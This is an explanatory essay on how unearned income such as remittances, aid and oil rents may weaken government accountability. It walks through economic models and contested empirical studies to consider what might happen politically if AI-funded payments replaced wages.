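# Unearned income and government accountability: what remittances suggest about an economy in which AI displaces work

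## Why would it matter to a government whether its citizens earn their income?

Governments depend on the people they govern for tax revenue and labor, and political scientists have long argued that this is one reason governments answer to them. Unearned income weakens that dependence. It is money that a household receives without its members working for it, or that a government receives without taxing residents' work. Governments get it from oil royalties and foreign aid, for example, and households get it from remittances, the money that migrants send to family members in their home country. Income from artificial intelligence that does work people used to do could become another example, possibly for both governments and households.

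Suppose three families on the same street have the same amount to spend. In one, both parents work at a garment factory, which deducts income tax from their pay. Another lives on what a son sends from building sites abroad. The third lives on a monthly payment that the government funds by taxing the profits of AI companies. The government then lets the local school fall apart. If the factory workers strike, emigrate or start working for cash, the treasury loses money and the factory loses output. The family with a son abroad pays little beyond sales tax, and if it can afford a private school, it has less reason to complain. The family on the AI payment has no labor or income tax to withhold, and the government can cut its payment. All three families can still vote if the country holds elections, but the other differences could affect how officials treat them.

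### What accountability rests on

Accountability here means citizens' ability to learn what a government does and to reward or punish it. For this, citizens need information about how big the budget is, which office spends it and what it ought to buy. They need motivation, since going to a council meeting takes an evening and voting out a patron may mean losing a favor. They also need bargaining power, meaning that officials lose something they care about when citizens are unhappy. Alvarado, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Public Resources and Accountability*, sort the research on taxation along the same lines. They point out that information and motivation affect whether citizens make demands, while bargaining power affects whether leaders have a reason to meet them.

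Paying taxes can give citizens both information about their government and a motive to hold it to account. Receiving a tax bill is informative in itself, and sometimes matters more than paying it. Alvarado and colleagues cite a field experiment in Congo in which the economist Jonathan Weigel randomized where officials collected a new property tax. Collection made citizens engage more with the government, apparently because it suggested to them that the state could spend more than they had thought, so engaging seemed worth the trouble. The usual argument about motivation relies on loss aversion. People mind losing money they once held more than missing out on money they never had, so a stolen tax payment angers them more than a stolen oil royalty. A related view is that people are motivated by a feeling of owning the public budget. That would be good news, because a government or a campaign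 group might be able to create the feeling without the tax.

Motivation also varies widely between places for reasons unrelated to taxes. Alvarado and colleagues cite surveys in African countries in which fewer than a quarter of respondents thought it was citizens' job to monitor elected officials, and 60% compared the relationship between citizen and government to that of child and parent. Citizens' demands do not always push a government toward better schools. Some people want a job for a nephew, and a politician who supplies one in return for a vote is practicing clientelism, which can flourish even where citizens are very demanding.

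Bargaining power is the hardest of the three to study. Researchers can give people information in an experiment, and they can prompt people to think of the budget as theirs, but they can hardly give a random half of villages real leverage over the state. So there is the least experimental evidence on bargaining power, which unearned income seems most likely to weaken.

### The fiscal contract

The standard explanation for citizens' bargaining power is the fiscal contract, an implicit exchange in which citizens pay taxes and the government gives them services and a say in return. MIT GOV/LAB's *Taxation and accountability in developing countries* describes it as taxpayers' expectation that their government will be accountable and democratic and will deliver public goods.

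A ruler needs money, but taxpayers can hide their wealth, move it or refuse to pay, and collecting by force is expensive. It may be cheaper to offer them something in return, such as protection, roads or a say in how the money is spent. If the ruler needs money every year, that say can become an institution. Robert Bates and Donald Lien formalized this argument in *A Note on Taxation, Development, and Representative Government* (1985), with the rise of Western European parliaments in mind. Their model predicts who will bear a new tax and who will gain control over policy when a ruler needs revenue.

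The people who gain control over a government by paying taxes may be only part of the public. Suppose a king wants 20 coins each from a farmer, whose wealth is a field, and a merchant, whose wealth is a warehouse of cloth. The king can simply take the farmer's coins because the field cannot be moved. But the merchant can ship his cloth abroad, so the king has to offer him something, perhaps a say over tariffs. By this logic, concessions go to whoever can most easily escape the tax. A fiscal contract can therefore include quite few people, and governments may have little reason to seek the support of those who pay small sums they cannot avoid.

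England is the textbook case of the link between taxes and representation. Under the pressure of war costs, seventeenth-century kings tried to raise money without Parliament through forced loans and the sale of monopolies. Civil war followed in 1642. The monarchy returned in 1660 on terms that confirmed Parliament's power over revenue, and after a second break in 1688 Parliament offered the crown to William and Mary on even stricter terms. The state then collected more tax than before and borrowed more easily. Elsewhere the link was messier. In France, near-bankruptcy forced the king to summon the Estates General in 1789 for the first time since 1614, which led to a revolution instead of a bargain.

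Historians and political scientists dispute even the English story. In the Scholars Strategy Network's *History Teaches That Taxing the Wealthy Gives Them a Stake*, Deborah Boucoyannis, a political scientist at George Washington University, reverses it. She argues that England became a constitutional state because its government was strong enough to demand large contributions from its most privileged subjects, and that the danger is a state too weak to tax the rich.

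Michael Herb objected in 2003 that, as Alvarado and colleagues summarize it, bargaining over taxes mattered only in medieval and early modern times. Assemblies then took a direct part in collecting taxes, and their members could negotiate as a body, which gave them leverage over the ruler. A modern employee has neither advantage, because her employer sends the money to the tax office before she sees it and no assembly of payroll taxpayers can refuse on her behalf. If Herb is right, ordinary citizens would lose less bargaining power by dropping off the tax rolls than fiscal contract theory implies, because they had little to begin with.

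This seems largely correct about formal haggling, but it doesn't rule out other ways that earning and paying taxes can matter. Modern taxpayers can still cheat more when they think the state is cheating them, so governments have some interest in their goodwill. Workers can strike or emigrate, which gives them leverage regardless of who collects taxes. And the effects of taxation on information and motivation never depended on an assembly. Current research supports a conditional version of the contract. *Enabling Tax Bargaining*, which deals with Ghana and Sierra Leone, concludes that taxation can make governments more responsive, but that it may amount to little more than enforced extraction where conditions do not allow bargaining.

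The kind of tax may matter too. De la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues (2020) argue in *Do Indirect Taxes Bite?* that taxes people barely notice, such as value-added tax included in shop prices, create much less public pressure than taxes people pay directly. Indirect taxes now make up most tax revenue worldwide. All three families pay tax at the shop, but only the factory workers get a payslip that shows a tax deduction.

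### Household first or treasury first

The political risks of unearned income depend partly on whether it reaches the government or households first. Oil royalties and most aid go to the government, which then has money it did not have to ask citizens for, and citizens depend on it for any share they receive. Researchers call a state that relies mainly on such income a rentier state, and many associate it with weak accountability. Remittances go directly to households, so the government cannot easily seize or direct them, and families owe officials nothing for the money.

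Remittances go to households, but governments also receive some of the money. *Is There a Remittance Trap?* (Chami, Ernst and colleagues, 2018) notes that families spend their remittances and that governments that tax consumption collect a share. It also argues that families with this financial cushion feel less need to press their governments for change. Some small states receive large amounts of both remittances and aid. Tonga's remittances came to about 43% of GDP in 2023, and aid supplied 51% of its national budget in 2023–2024, according to an essay on the Devpolicy Blog. The essay argues that remittances steady households while aid steadies the government, so that each makes the other politically tolerable. It acknowledges that this is conjecture.

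Remittances are unearned income for the family that receives them, but someone worked for the money. When a son works on a building site abroad, any tax withheld from his wages goes to the country where he works, and his home government gets neither his labor nor his income tax. His family has income that doesn't depend on a local employer. Unlike an AI payment, that income also comes from a relative who may have opinions about how the home country is run and whom no one there can fire.

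The worry about AI combines the two routes. If AI systems did most of the work people are now paid for, wages would shrink, and so would taxes on wages. The government might instead tax the companies that own the systems, or take a share in them, and pay citizens from the proceeds. Citizens would then depend on the government for their income, while the government would no longer depend on them for revenue or for much of the country's output. Some writers call this the "intelligence curse", after the "resource curse" of oil states. The fear is that, even if elections continued, officials who no longer needed citizens' taxes or work would find it easier, over the years, to ignore them or rewrite the rules. By Bates and Lien's logic, the government would still bargain over taxes, but with the AI companies, which would be paying them and might be able to threaten to leave.

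No country has yet lived this way, so the evidence has to come from people who already get income from outside the local economy. Much of that evidence concerns remittances.

### How much money migrants send

Remittances worldwide came to an estimated $856 billion in 2024, of which $653 billion went to low- and middle-income countries, according to the World Bank's *Cutting the cost of sending money home*. The UN's International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD) separately puts the flow to these countries at $728.6 billion in 2025, up 94% since 2016. According to Global Issues' *Money sent home by migrants nearly doubles in a decade* (2026), some 220 million people send money to about 1.1 billion relatives. They typically send $300 to $400 nine or ten times a year, so a family might receive $2,700 to $4,000 a year. About three quarters of the total goes on immediate needs such as food,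 shelter and utilities.

Remittances matter to politics more as a share of the economy than as a dollar total. India received $138 billion in 2024, according to the World Bank's *Tracking the changing role of foreign direct investment and remittances*, but that was under 4% of its GDP. Lumistats' *Remittances Received by Country*, which republishes World Bank data, lists nine countries where remittances exceeded a fifth of GDP in 2025: Tajikistan (57.7%), Tonga (39.3%), Nepal (32.3%), Honduras (30.1%), El Salvador (27.5%), the Gambia (23.8%), Samoa (22.4%), and Guatemala and Lesotho (20.8% each). The list omits Nicaragua, which IFAD puts at 27%. The median country's share is 2.1%. So the countries where remittances could plausibly reshape politics are mostly small and poor.

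These numbers deserve some caution. In December 2024 the World Bank expected $685 billion to reach low- and middle-income countries that year, $32 billion more than it later estimated. Its figure for India was later revised up, from $129 billion to $138 billion. As Our World in Data (2026) explains in *Money sent or brought back by migrants as a share of GDP*, the World Bank counts more than transfers between households. It also includes the pay of seasonal, border and other short-term workers, such as the wages a fruit picker brings home after three months abroad. Clemens (2026) writes in *The Geography of Remittances* that the available information on remittances has only deteriorated in recent years.

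### Telling cause from coincidence

Suppose countries that receive more remittances also have more corrupt governments. The remittances might cause the corruption. Corruption might also cause the remittances, because people leave badly run countries and then send money home. Or a war may have caused both by driving people out and wrecking the courts. Studies of remittances mostly rely on two tools to separate these possibilities.

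Country fixed effects compare each country with itself over time. Honduras receives 30.1% of GDP in remittances and Uruguay 0.2%, but the two differ in so many ways that comparing their corruption says little about remittances. With fixed effects, the researcher asks whether Honduras was more corrupt than its own average in the years when it received more than its own average. In symbols,

$$y_{it} = \beta R_{it} + \alpha_i + \varepsilon_{it}$$

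where $y_{it}$ is corruption in country $i$ in year $t$, $R_{it}$ is remittances, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is everything else. The term $\alpha_i$ is a separate constant for each country. It absorbs whatever stays the same there, such as geography or colonial history, and $\beta$ is the effect the researcher wants. The method cannot remove things that change, so a war that breaks out halfway through the period still confuses the result. It also discards all the differences between countries, which is a real cost when corruption scores barely move from one year to the next.

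An instrumental variable is an outside factor that shifts remittances and affects the outcome only through them. For example, a construction boom in a Gulf state increases remittances to countries with many workers there, for reasons unrelated to how their own officials behave. Suppose those countries' remittances rise by 2 points of GDP relative to other countries, and their score on a 100-point corruption scale worsens by 1 point relative to the others. If the boom affected corruption only through remittances, each extra point of GDP in remittances worsened the score by half a point.

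Studies that use Gulf booms as an instrument for remittances assume that the booms affect politics in the workers' home countries only through remittances, and the data cannot fully test this. A Gulf boom often follows a rise in the oil price, which also raises fuel prices in those countries and may disrupt their politics directly. The estimate would then attribute the effects of fuel prices to remittances. An instrument that has little effect on remittances also makes the estimate unreliable, because the calculation divides by that small effect and magnifies any error. When two studies of remittances and corruption disagree, their instruments are often worth checking first.

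## How could money sent to families lead a government to serve them worse?

Remittances go in small sums to millions of homes, and governments mostly leave them untaxed, so it isn't obvious how they could corrupt a government. The World Bank argued in 2006 that they might not damage institutions as oil does. *Remittances and Institutions* (Abdih, Chami and colleagues, 2008) gave a reason to doubt this, and a 2010 version developed it further.

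The argument relies on private substitution, in which families buy for themselves what the state should provide. If the public school gets worse, a family with a son abroad can pay for a tutor. The family then suffers less from the school's decline, so officials who care at all about families' welfare have less reason to prevent it. This is a form of moral hazard, because the government serves families worse when money from elsewhere shields those families from the consequences.

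### The model

One typical family stands for the whole country. It earns income $y$ at home, pays tax at rate $t$, and receives remittances $R$, which the government does not tax. It spends $c$ on private goods such as food and $g$ on a service such as schooling. The government provides an amount $G$ of the same service at the same quality. The family's well-being is

$$U = \alpha \log c + (1-\alpha)\log(g+G)$$

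where $\alpha$ is the weight the family puts on private goods. The logarithms mean that an extra coin matters less to a family that already has a lot. The family cannot spend more than its after-tax income plus remittances, so $(1-t)y + R = c + g$.

Because public and private schooling are interchangeable here, the family in effect counts the government's provision as part of its purse. It devotes the share $1-\alpha$ of the whole purse to schooling, and buys whatever part of that the government hasn't supplied:

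$$g = (1-\alpha)\left[(1-t)y + R + G\right] - G$$

The government collects $ty$ in tax. It spends $G$ on the service, and officials divert the rest, $s$, to their own purposes. They maximize $\beta \log s + (1-\beta)U$, where $\beta$ measures how selfish they are. Abdih and colleagues include $U$ because, they argue, a government with no concern for families' welfare could not stay in power.

Officials move first. They know how families will respond to a worse school, while each family takes the school as it finds it, because no family can change the budget alone. (Economists call a game with this order of moves a Stackelberg game.) Officials keep diverting money until their gain from one more coin equals the weight they give to the family's loss of it. The result is

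$$s = \beta(y+R), \qquad G = ty - \beta(y+R)$$

So officials divert more when remittances rise, and they take the difference out of the public service.

### A worked example

Suppose income is 100, the tax rate is 0.3, $\beta$ is 0.1 and $\alpha$ is 0.7. Without remittances, the family takes home 70 and the government collects 30. Officials gain $\beta/s$ from diverting one more unit, where $s$ is the amount they divert. They weigh this against a loss of $1-\beta$ divided by the family's purse, which is its take-home income plus government spending on the school. If they divert 10, they spend 20 on the school and the purse is 70 + 20 = 90. The gain is then 0.1/10 and the loss 0.9/90, both equal to 0.01, so officials stop there. The family wants 30% of its purse, or 27, spent on schooling. The government supplies 20 of that and the family buys 7.

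Now the son abroad sends 20. If officials still diverted 10, the family's purse would be 110, and the loss from diverting another coin would be only about 0.008, less than the 0.01 they would gain. So they divert more, stopping at 12, when gain and loss are equal again. Public provision falls from 20 to 18, and the family's own purchases rise from 7 to 14.4.

The family is still better off than before. Officials have captured 2 of the 20 without taking any of the remittance directly, by letting the school decline and leaving the family to fill the gap. Abdih and colleagues note that remittances still benefit the family that receives them, but less so the more selfish the government is.

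### What is special about untaxed money

Suppose the family had received the extra 20 as a raise at the garment factory instead.

| | No extra income | 20 in remittances | 20 more in taxed wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax revenue | 30 | 30 | 36 |
| Officials divert | 10 | 12 | 12 |
| Public provision of the service | 20 | 18 | 24 |
| Family's own purchases of the service | 7 | 14.4 | 8.4 |
| Service in total | 27 | 32.4 | 32.4 |
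| Family's other spending | 63 | 75.6 | 75.6 |

Officials divert 12 in both cases, because diversion in this model is always a constant share of total income, here 10%, wherever the income comes from. The family also ends up with the same amounts of food and schooling. The school improves with wages because they bring in 6 more in tax, not because someone in the family worked for them. With remittances, officials take their larger cut from the same revenue, so the diverted share of the budget rises from a third to 40%.

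The prediction of worse services depends heavily on the assumption that remittances escape tax entirely, but governments usually collect some value-added tax when families spend them. Abdih and colleagues mention this tax as another way remittances encourage corruption, since a larger tax base makes diversion easier, but they leave it out of their equations. Including it weakens their case. If sales taxes captured 10% of the 20, revenue would rise by 2, which would exactly cover the extra diversion, and the school would keep its 20. If the taxes captured more, the school would get more. Public provision falls only if the tax rate on spent remittances is lower than $\beta$.

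The model also fits poorly with the fiscal contract, because the amount officials divert doesn't depend on the tax rate. If the rate rises from 30% to 35%, officials still take 10. Taxed citizens get better schools because more revenue is left after officials take their 10, and paying tax gives them no extra leverage over officials.

Abdih and colleagues point out that the government could raise taxes instead of cutting spending. In the example, it could keep spending 20 on the school and raise the tax rate to 32%. Officials would still end up with 12, and the family would be as well off as if the school's funding had been cut. But a researcher who looked only at education spending would find no effect from remittances.

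### Families have to be able to buy the service

In the 2008 version of the paper, remittances don't change what the government provides if families cannot buy the service privately. With the numbers above, the government provides about 21.9 and officials divert about 8.1, whether the son sends 20 or nothing. The family can buy more food with money from abroad, but that doesn't make up for a bad school, so officials have no new reason to let the school decline.

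The same holds if families could buy the service but don't. Suppose the family cares less about schooling, so that $\alpha$ is 0.8. Without remittances, it is content with the roughly 19.3 that the government provides and buys nothing extra. Provision stays at that level until remittances reach about 7, when the family starts paying for tutors and the government starts cutting. So in a poor place where few families pay for schooling or health care, small remittances might not affect public services.

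Abdih and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume that families can't buy substitutes for public services. Families in many poor countries do pay for schools, clinics and guards. Emigrants from the same town sometimes even pool money through hometown associations to build roads there. But nobody can buy a working court or an honest customs service this way, so the argument applies much better to some parts of government than to others.

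Gautier and Vatsa (2023), in *Corruption, remittances, and public goods*, extend the model by letting the government also spend money on attracting remittances, for example by making it easier to work abroad, as the Philippines does through an official agency. They find that with this one added option, corruption can either rise or fall when sending money home gets cheaper. If families already buy a lot of the service privately, corruption can rise, as in the original model. If they buy little and their need is great enough, the government may do better by spending more on the service and on attracting remittances, which leaves less to divert.

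### Nobody votes or complains

Abdih and colleagues conclude that remittances reduce families' incentive to hold the government accountable, but their model doesn't show this. Its families choose between food and tutors, and they never vote, protest or monitor the government. Politics enters the model only through $\beta$, which might be low in a country where voters remove corrupt officials, but the model treats it as fixed. The 2010 version does assume that $\beta$ is below the tax rate, because a greedier government would easily lose power.

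If remittances made families less watchful and $\beta$ rose from 0.1 to 0.15, officials would divert 18 instead of 12, and the school would get 12 instead of 18. If money from abroad instead made families harder to intimidate and $\beta$ fell to 0.08, officials would divert 9.6, less than before any remittances arrived. In this example, a fall in $\beta$ to about 0.083 would cancel the whole effect. Modest changes in how closely people watch their government could therefore matter more than the mechanism in the model.

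The equations give some support to the accountability claim if families can cooperate. Abdih and colleagues mention that families might force officials to spend more if they all bought less of the service privately, but dismiss this as unrealistic. If every family in the example refused to pay for tutors, the government would raise provision to about 21.9, and families would be slightly better off, even with remittances of 20. But richer families give up more by refusing, and once remittances pass about 27, a boycott would leave them worse off. Extra wages would not undermine the boycott this way, because the taxes on them would pay for better schools. So untaxed income can make collective pressure less attractive, though only for families that could organize it.

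Migrants may also send less when the government tends to divert more. The 2008 paper describes this in words, as an extension in which migrants choose how much to send. Sending less would limit officials' gains, but the family would also lose some income.

### The family next door

A model with one typical family leaves out families that receive nothing from abroad. Suppose instead that half the families receive 40 and half receive nothing, so the average is still 20, and that officials care about all of them equally. The same equations give public provision of about 18.4, slightly more than 18, because officials take some account of the families that cannot make up for the cut. The families with migrants abroad are much better off. The others had 90 before, counting the value of the school, and now have about 88.4 because they pay the same taxes for a worse school.

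This also weakens the assumption that families don't care who provides the service. A family on a modest income usually gains from a public school even if it could afford a private one, because richer people's taxes cover part of the cost. It might well spend remittances on something else and still want the public school.

The effect can also differ between places. *Spillover effects of remittances on local public spending in developing economies* models several localities whose public services benefit one another. Under some conditions, remittances to families in one locality raise government spending there and reduce it elsewhere. A study of only the receiving locality would then find that remittances had improved services, and would miss the families elsewhere who lost out.

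### Why autocrats might divert more

In Abdih and colleagues' model, officials divert money because they value the money itself. The political scientist Faisal Ahmed argues in *Remittances Deteriorate Governance* (2013) that governments divert money to stay in office. He says every government spends partly on welfare goods for the general population and partly on patronage, meaning jobs and money that reward its supporters. Autocrats put more weight on patronage. When remittances make families richer, an autocrat can cut health care or schooling and spend the savings on the people who keep him in power.

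Ahmed relies here on selectorate theory, which the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita developed with colleagues. It holds that what leaders spend money on depends on how many people's support they need. Suppose a ruler has 10 million subjects and 10 million coins to spend. If he needs the support of half the population, he can give each supporter only two coins, which won't buy much loyalty, and a good road may please more people. If he needs only 1,000 officers and officials, he can give each of them 10,000 coins. Ahmed adds that such a ruler has little reason to fight corruption, since clean government benefits everyone and letting supporters steal is a useful way to reward their loyalty.

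In terms of the earlier model, Ahmed's argument amounts to giving autocracies a higher $\beta$. With $\beta$ at 0.05, remittances of 20 reduce spending on the school from 25 to 24. With $\beta$ at 0.2, they reduce it from 10 to 6, a cut four times as large from a lower starting point. If officials use the money they divert from the school to keep the army loyal, the ruler becomes harder to remove, so remittances might strengthen autocracy over time even though none of them go directly to the treasury.

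Ahmed (2017), in *The Political Economy of Unearned Foreign Income*, compares this with foreign aid. Aid adds to the government's budget, and an autocrat spends a large share of it on patronage, which Ahmed calls an income effect. With remittances, families spend more on private schools and clinics, and the government spends a little less on public ones, which he calls a substitution effect. Both effects free up money for patronage, but the substitution effect depends on families actually buying the services. Ahmed first combined the two in a 2012 article, and a 2014 corrigendum added a citation to Abdih and colleagues' 2008 paper that the article should have included. The two accounts of private substitution are therefore better read as versions of one argument than as independent support for it.

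Ahmed's version of the argument requires ordinary families to have some influence over the ruler, but not much. An autocrat would have no reason to fund schools if families had no influence, and would not dare to cut that funding if they had a lot. Between these extremes, the argument works best if families judge the government by how comfortable they are overall, and less well if they resent paying for a tutor when there is a public school nearby.

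Some of Ahmed's later work suggests that families may judge the government by their own comfort. *Remittances and incumbency* (2016) models how much an incumbent must pay for the vote of someone who dislikes it. If voting for the incumbent feels to her like losing a tenth of her income, and she has 70 after tax, her vote costs about 7.8. With another 20 from abroad it costs 10, so remittances make votes more expensive to buy. But people who feel richer also tend to think that the economy is doing well and to credit the government for it, even when the extra money is wages from a foreign employer. If feeling richer halved her dislike, her vote would cost about 4.7. Ahmed concludes that someone who strongly dislikes the incumbent is more likely to vote for it if she receives remittances than if she doesn't.

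### Moral hazard within the family

Economists who study remittances also use "moral hazard" to describe the behavior of the families who receive the money, rather than of officials. Chami, Fullenkamp and Jahjah (2005) use it this way in *Are Immigrant Remittance Flows a Source of Capital for Development*. A migrant cannot see how hard his relatives are working. If he hears that the harvest was poor, he doesn't know whether the cause was bad weather or his brother's lack of effort, and he may send money either way. The brother then has less reason to weed the field. The 2003 working paper behind the article predicts that remittances will slow economic growth for this reason, and reports that they did so across a large sample of countries. Abdih and colleagues summarize the harm as fewer hours of work and riskier investment.

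When relatives work less because a migrant son sends money home, they take advantage of him, which lowers output and may disappoint him. Officials who divert more public money take advantage of the families, whose public services get worse. Either can happen without the other, since a family could work as hard as ever while its school declines, or cut its hours under an honest government. Cutting hours isn't always a problem. If a mother gives up a night shift to look after her children, her son may be glad that his money made it possible.

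The remedies differ as well. A migrant can pay school fees directly instead of sending cash, or make the money conditional on something he can check. That does not stop officials from cutting the school budget, and may make it easier for them. Some economists recommend giving oil revenue to citizens so that officials cannot live off it, but this would not solve the problem either. Abdih and colleagues point out that remittances already go straight to households and officials still divert more public money, which also bears on proposals to pay citizens from AI profits. They suggest instead that international financial institutions make their help with remittance flows conditional on government accountability.

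The two kinds of moral hazard can also add up. Abdih and colleagues hold income at home fixed. If the family in the example instead responded to the 20 from its son by working a tenth less, it would earn 90, and tax revenue would fall from 30 to 27. Officials would divert 11, leaving 16 for the school, compared with 20 before the remittances and 18 if the family had kept working as before. Officials' extra diversion would account for only 1 of the 4 lost, and lower tax revenue for the other 3. Someone who looked only at the school's budget could easily blame corruption for the whole drop.

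## Do countries that receive more remittances have more corrupt governments?

In a simple comparison, they do. Ahmed looked at 57 poor countries without oil between 1984 and 2004. The least corrupt received remittances worth about 2% of GDP, and the most corrupt about 4.9%. Officials may divert more public money when families have income from abroad, but the same pattern could arise if people leave badly run countries and send money home. Researchers who have tried to separate the two explanations have reached opposite conclusions.

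### The evidence for a curse

Abdih and colleagues tested their model on 111 countries. They averaged each country's remittances, as a share of GDP, over 1990 to 2000 and compared the average with the World Bank's score for control of corruption in 2000. After accounting for income per head, energy extraction and either the origin of the legal system or the main religions, they found that countries with more remittances controlled corruption less well.

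Because corruption may cause emigration, the study used an instrument, the share of a country's land within 100 kilometers of the sea. People in coastal countries emigrate more, and corruption doesn't affect where the coastline is. Economists measure an instrument's strength with an F-statistic, which by a common rule of thumb should be at least 10. It was 7.6 in one version of the analysis and almost 10 in the other, which is borderline. In both versions, higher remittances were still associated with worse control of corruption, and a test that allows for weak instruments supported the result.

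Abdih and colleagues then ran the same analysis on other World Bank scores. Government effectiveness and the rule of law were also worse where remittances were higher. Regulatory quality was not, nor was "voice and accountability", which covers how freely citizens can choose their government, speak, organize and publish. They take this to mean that remittances affect only the parts of government where officials can divert money. But "voice and accountability" is the score closest to accountability, so their conclusion that families hold officials less to account has little direct support. However, the score rates citizens' freedom to complain, not how often they do it.

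Ahmed's 2013 article reports a much larger effect. His corruption scores come from the International Country Risk Guide, a commercial service that rates countries from 0 to 6. Gulf states hire many of their foreign workers from other Muslim countries, so he used Gulf oil booms to build an instrument for remittances. He multiplied each year's oil price by the logarithm of each Muslim country's distance from Mecca, reasoning that nearer countries send more workers. With this instrument, he estimates that extra remittances worth 1% of GDP raise a country's corruption score by about 0.32 points. An increase of one standard deviation raises it by 1.5 points, about the gap between Costa Rica and Sri Lanka. The effect is larger in more autocratic countries, as his theory predicts.

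He also found that in countries receiving more remittances, governments spent a larger share of their budgets on employees' pay and a smaller share on transfers, and fewer infants got measles vaccinations. Ahmed reads the higher pay as patronage, though teachers and nurses are public employees too. His estimates give little support to the idea that families bought the health care their governments stopped providing. For each extra 1% of GDP in remittances, public health spending fell by 0.34% of GDP, while families' own spending rose by only 0.025%, far too little to replace it. Neither figure is statistically distinguishable from zero.

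Ahmed (2012) studied whether unearned income keeps rulers in office. Using data on 97 countries from 1975 to 2004, he estimated how likely each government was to fall, given how long it had already lasted. In more autocratic countries, both governments and whole regimes fell less often when aid and remittances were higher. He treated aid and remittances together as unearned foreign income, so his result doesn't show whether remittances alone would have the same effect.

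Majeed, in *Corruption and Remittances*, also found that remittances raise corruption, but by much less than Ahmed did. Across 146 countries, an increase of one standard deviation in remittances raised corruption by 0.33 points, or a quarter of a standard deviation of the corruption index. Ahmed's 1.5 points is about 1.4 standard deviations of his own index, more than five times as large.

### The evidence against

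In *Do Foreign Remittances Fuel or Fight Against Corruption?* (2026), Islam and Lee find that remittances improve control of corruption in developing countries. The result holds when they compare each country with itself over time, when they remove shocks that hit all countries in the same year, and when they use instrumental variables. They find a larger benefit where incomes are lower and democracy is weaker, whereas Ahmed expects the most harm in autocracies. They also think remittances reduce corruption indirectly by promoting growth and democracy. They had studied the effect on democracy in *Do Foreign Remittances Promote Democracy?* (2023).

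*In search of the remittances resource curse across developing countries* (Ramkissoon, Deonanan and colleagues, 2025) finds that remittances have no effect on corruption on average. The study used a new instrument and two measures of corruption for 135 developing countries from 1996 to 2020, and taking democracy and the rule of law into account made no difference. When the effect was estimated separately for cleaner and more corrupt countries, remittances seemed to increase corruption in the cleaner ones and reduce it in the more corrupt ones, which is roughly the reverse of what the curse theory predicts. But estimates of this kind compare the whole spread of corruption scores with and without remittances. They suggest that remittances narrow the spread, but they don't show that any particular corrupt country became cleaner.

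Tyburski (2014), in *Curse or Cure?*, expects the effect to depend on the type of government. Like Ahmed, he thinks autocrats are more likely to treat remittances as a chance to spend more on patronage, and he adds that their citizens risk more and achieve less by complaining. In a democracy, complaining is less risky and politicians need votes from more people. His data on 127 developing countries from 2000 to 2010 generally fit this. He also found that, within both Mexico and India, states with more remittances tended to have less corruption. These comparisons are useful because states in one country share a constitution and a currency, although states that send many migrants may differ from others in ways he could not measure.

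Another study often cited in this debate, *Remittance–institutional quality nexus* (Lacheheb, Ismail and colleagues, 2021), doesn't measure corruption. It covers democracy, political stability and civil liberties in 97 developing countries from 2009 to 2017. All three improved with remittances up to a turning point and got worse beyond it. Moderate remittances might help and very large ones harm, but few countries receive very large remittances, so a handful of cases like Tajikistan could determine where the turning point falls.

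### Is the coastline a fair test?

Coastal countries differ from landlocked ones in many ways besides emigration. Abdih and colleagues found that coastal countries are richer and more urban, trade more and have lower infant mortality. They argue that any differences their controls missed would make remittances look less harmful than they are, because countries with these traits tend to have better institutions.

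That holds only if having a coastline does not harm government in ways unrelated to remittances. Coastal countries have ports, for example, and customs posts are among the easier places for officials to collect bribes. If ports made coastal countries more corrupt, Abdih and colleagues would wrongly attribute that corruption to remittances.

They also tried a second instrument, a country's distance from the nearest big source of remittances, such as the United States or the Gulf. When they left out European countries, they found a statistically significant harmful effect of remittances if they controlled for legal origin, but not if they controlled for religion. Both sets of estimates compare countries at a single point in time, without country fixed effects.

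### Oil prices and the distance from Mecca

Ahmed does compare each country with itself, but his estimate depends enormously on whether he uses the instrument.

| What Ahmed estimated | Points added to the corruption score by an extra 1% of GDP | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Remittances, all 57 countries, no instrument | 0.019 | 0.018 |
| Remittances, Muslim countries only, no instrument | 0.044 | 0.038 |
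| Remittances, all 57 countries, with the instrument | 0.323 | 0.151 |
| Foreign aid, with the same instrument | 0.27 | 0.156 |

An estimate less than about twice its standard error, a measure of uncertainty, is hard to tell from zero. Ahmed therefore finds no clear effect without the instrument, but the estimate is 17 times as large with it.

The increase from 0.019 to 0.323 is odd if the main worry is that corruption drives people abroad. That would make remittances look more harmful than they are, so correcting for it should lower the estimate. Ahmed argues that the plain estimate is too close to zero because official records miss part of the money, especially in poorer countries. But underreporting can also push an estimate up. If a government recorded half of what arrived each year, each recorded dollar would stand for two, and the plain estimate would be double the true effect. Purely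 random errors do pull estimates toward zero, but to shrink 0.323 to 0.019 they would have to make up about 94% of the variation in remittances that the plain estimate uses, which is hard to believe.

The size of the effect is hard to believe too. Jordan's remittances averaged 18.2% of GDP and its corruption score averaged 2.7. At 0.323 points for each 1% of GDP, remittances would account for 5.9 points of that score. Without remittances, Jordan would score about −3 on a scale that starts at 0. The effect might level off as remittances grow, but then the estimate would be a poor guide to the countries that receive the most.

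Large estimates of this kind are common in political science. Lal, Lockhart and colleagues (2023), in *How Much Should We Trust Instrumental Variable Estimates in Political Science?*, reran the analyses in 67 articles from three leading journals. In 68 of the 70 research designs, the estimate with an instrument was larger than the estimate without one, and in 24 it was at least five times as large. In the non-experimental designs, the gap tended to be wider when the instrument was weaker. Lal and colleagues think the main reason for the gap is that many instruments also affect the outcome through something other than the variable being studied, and that weak instruments magnify the resulting error.

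Ahmed's instrument passes the usual rule of thumb for strength, with an F-statistic of 13.7, but the estimate is only 2.14 times its standard error. Lal and colleagues also apply a stricter test, which requires a higher ratio when the instrument is weaker. At an F of 10, the required ratio is 3.43 instead of the usual 1.96. It is a little lower at 13.7, but Ahmed's result would still fall well short. Some econometricians consider the stricter test unnecessary when there is only one instrument, so failing it does not by itself invalidate the result.

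Another difficulty is that the result comes from few countries. The instrument varies only for the eleven that Ahmed classes as Muslim: Bangladesh, Guinea, Jordan, Lebanon, Mali, Morocco, Niger, Pakistan, Senegal, Sudan and Turkey. Their corruption scores stayed the same from one year to the next 84.5% of the time, which leaves only about 30 changes in two decades. Most improvements came before 1995, when oil was cheap, and most of the deterioration came later, as oil prices rose. Corruption in the other countries followed a similar but weaker pattern. Ahmed's main analysis controls for a steady trend over time but not for shocks in particular years, so it may attribute some of this shared pattern to remittances.

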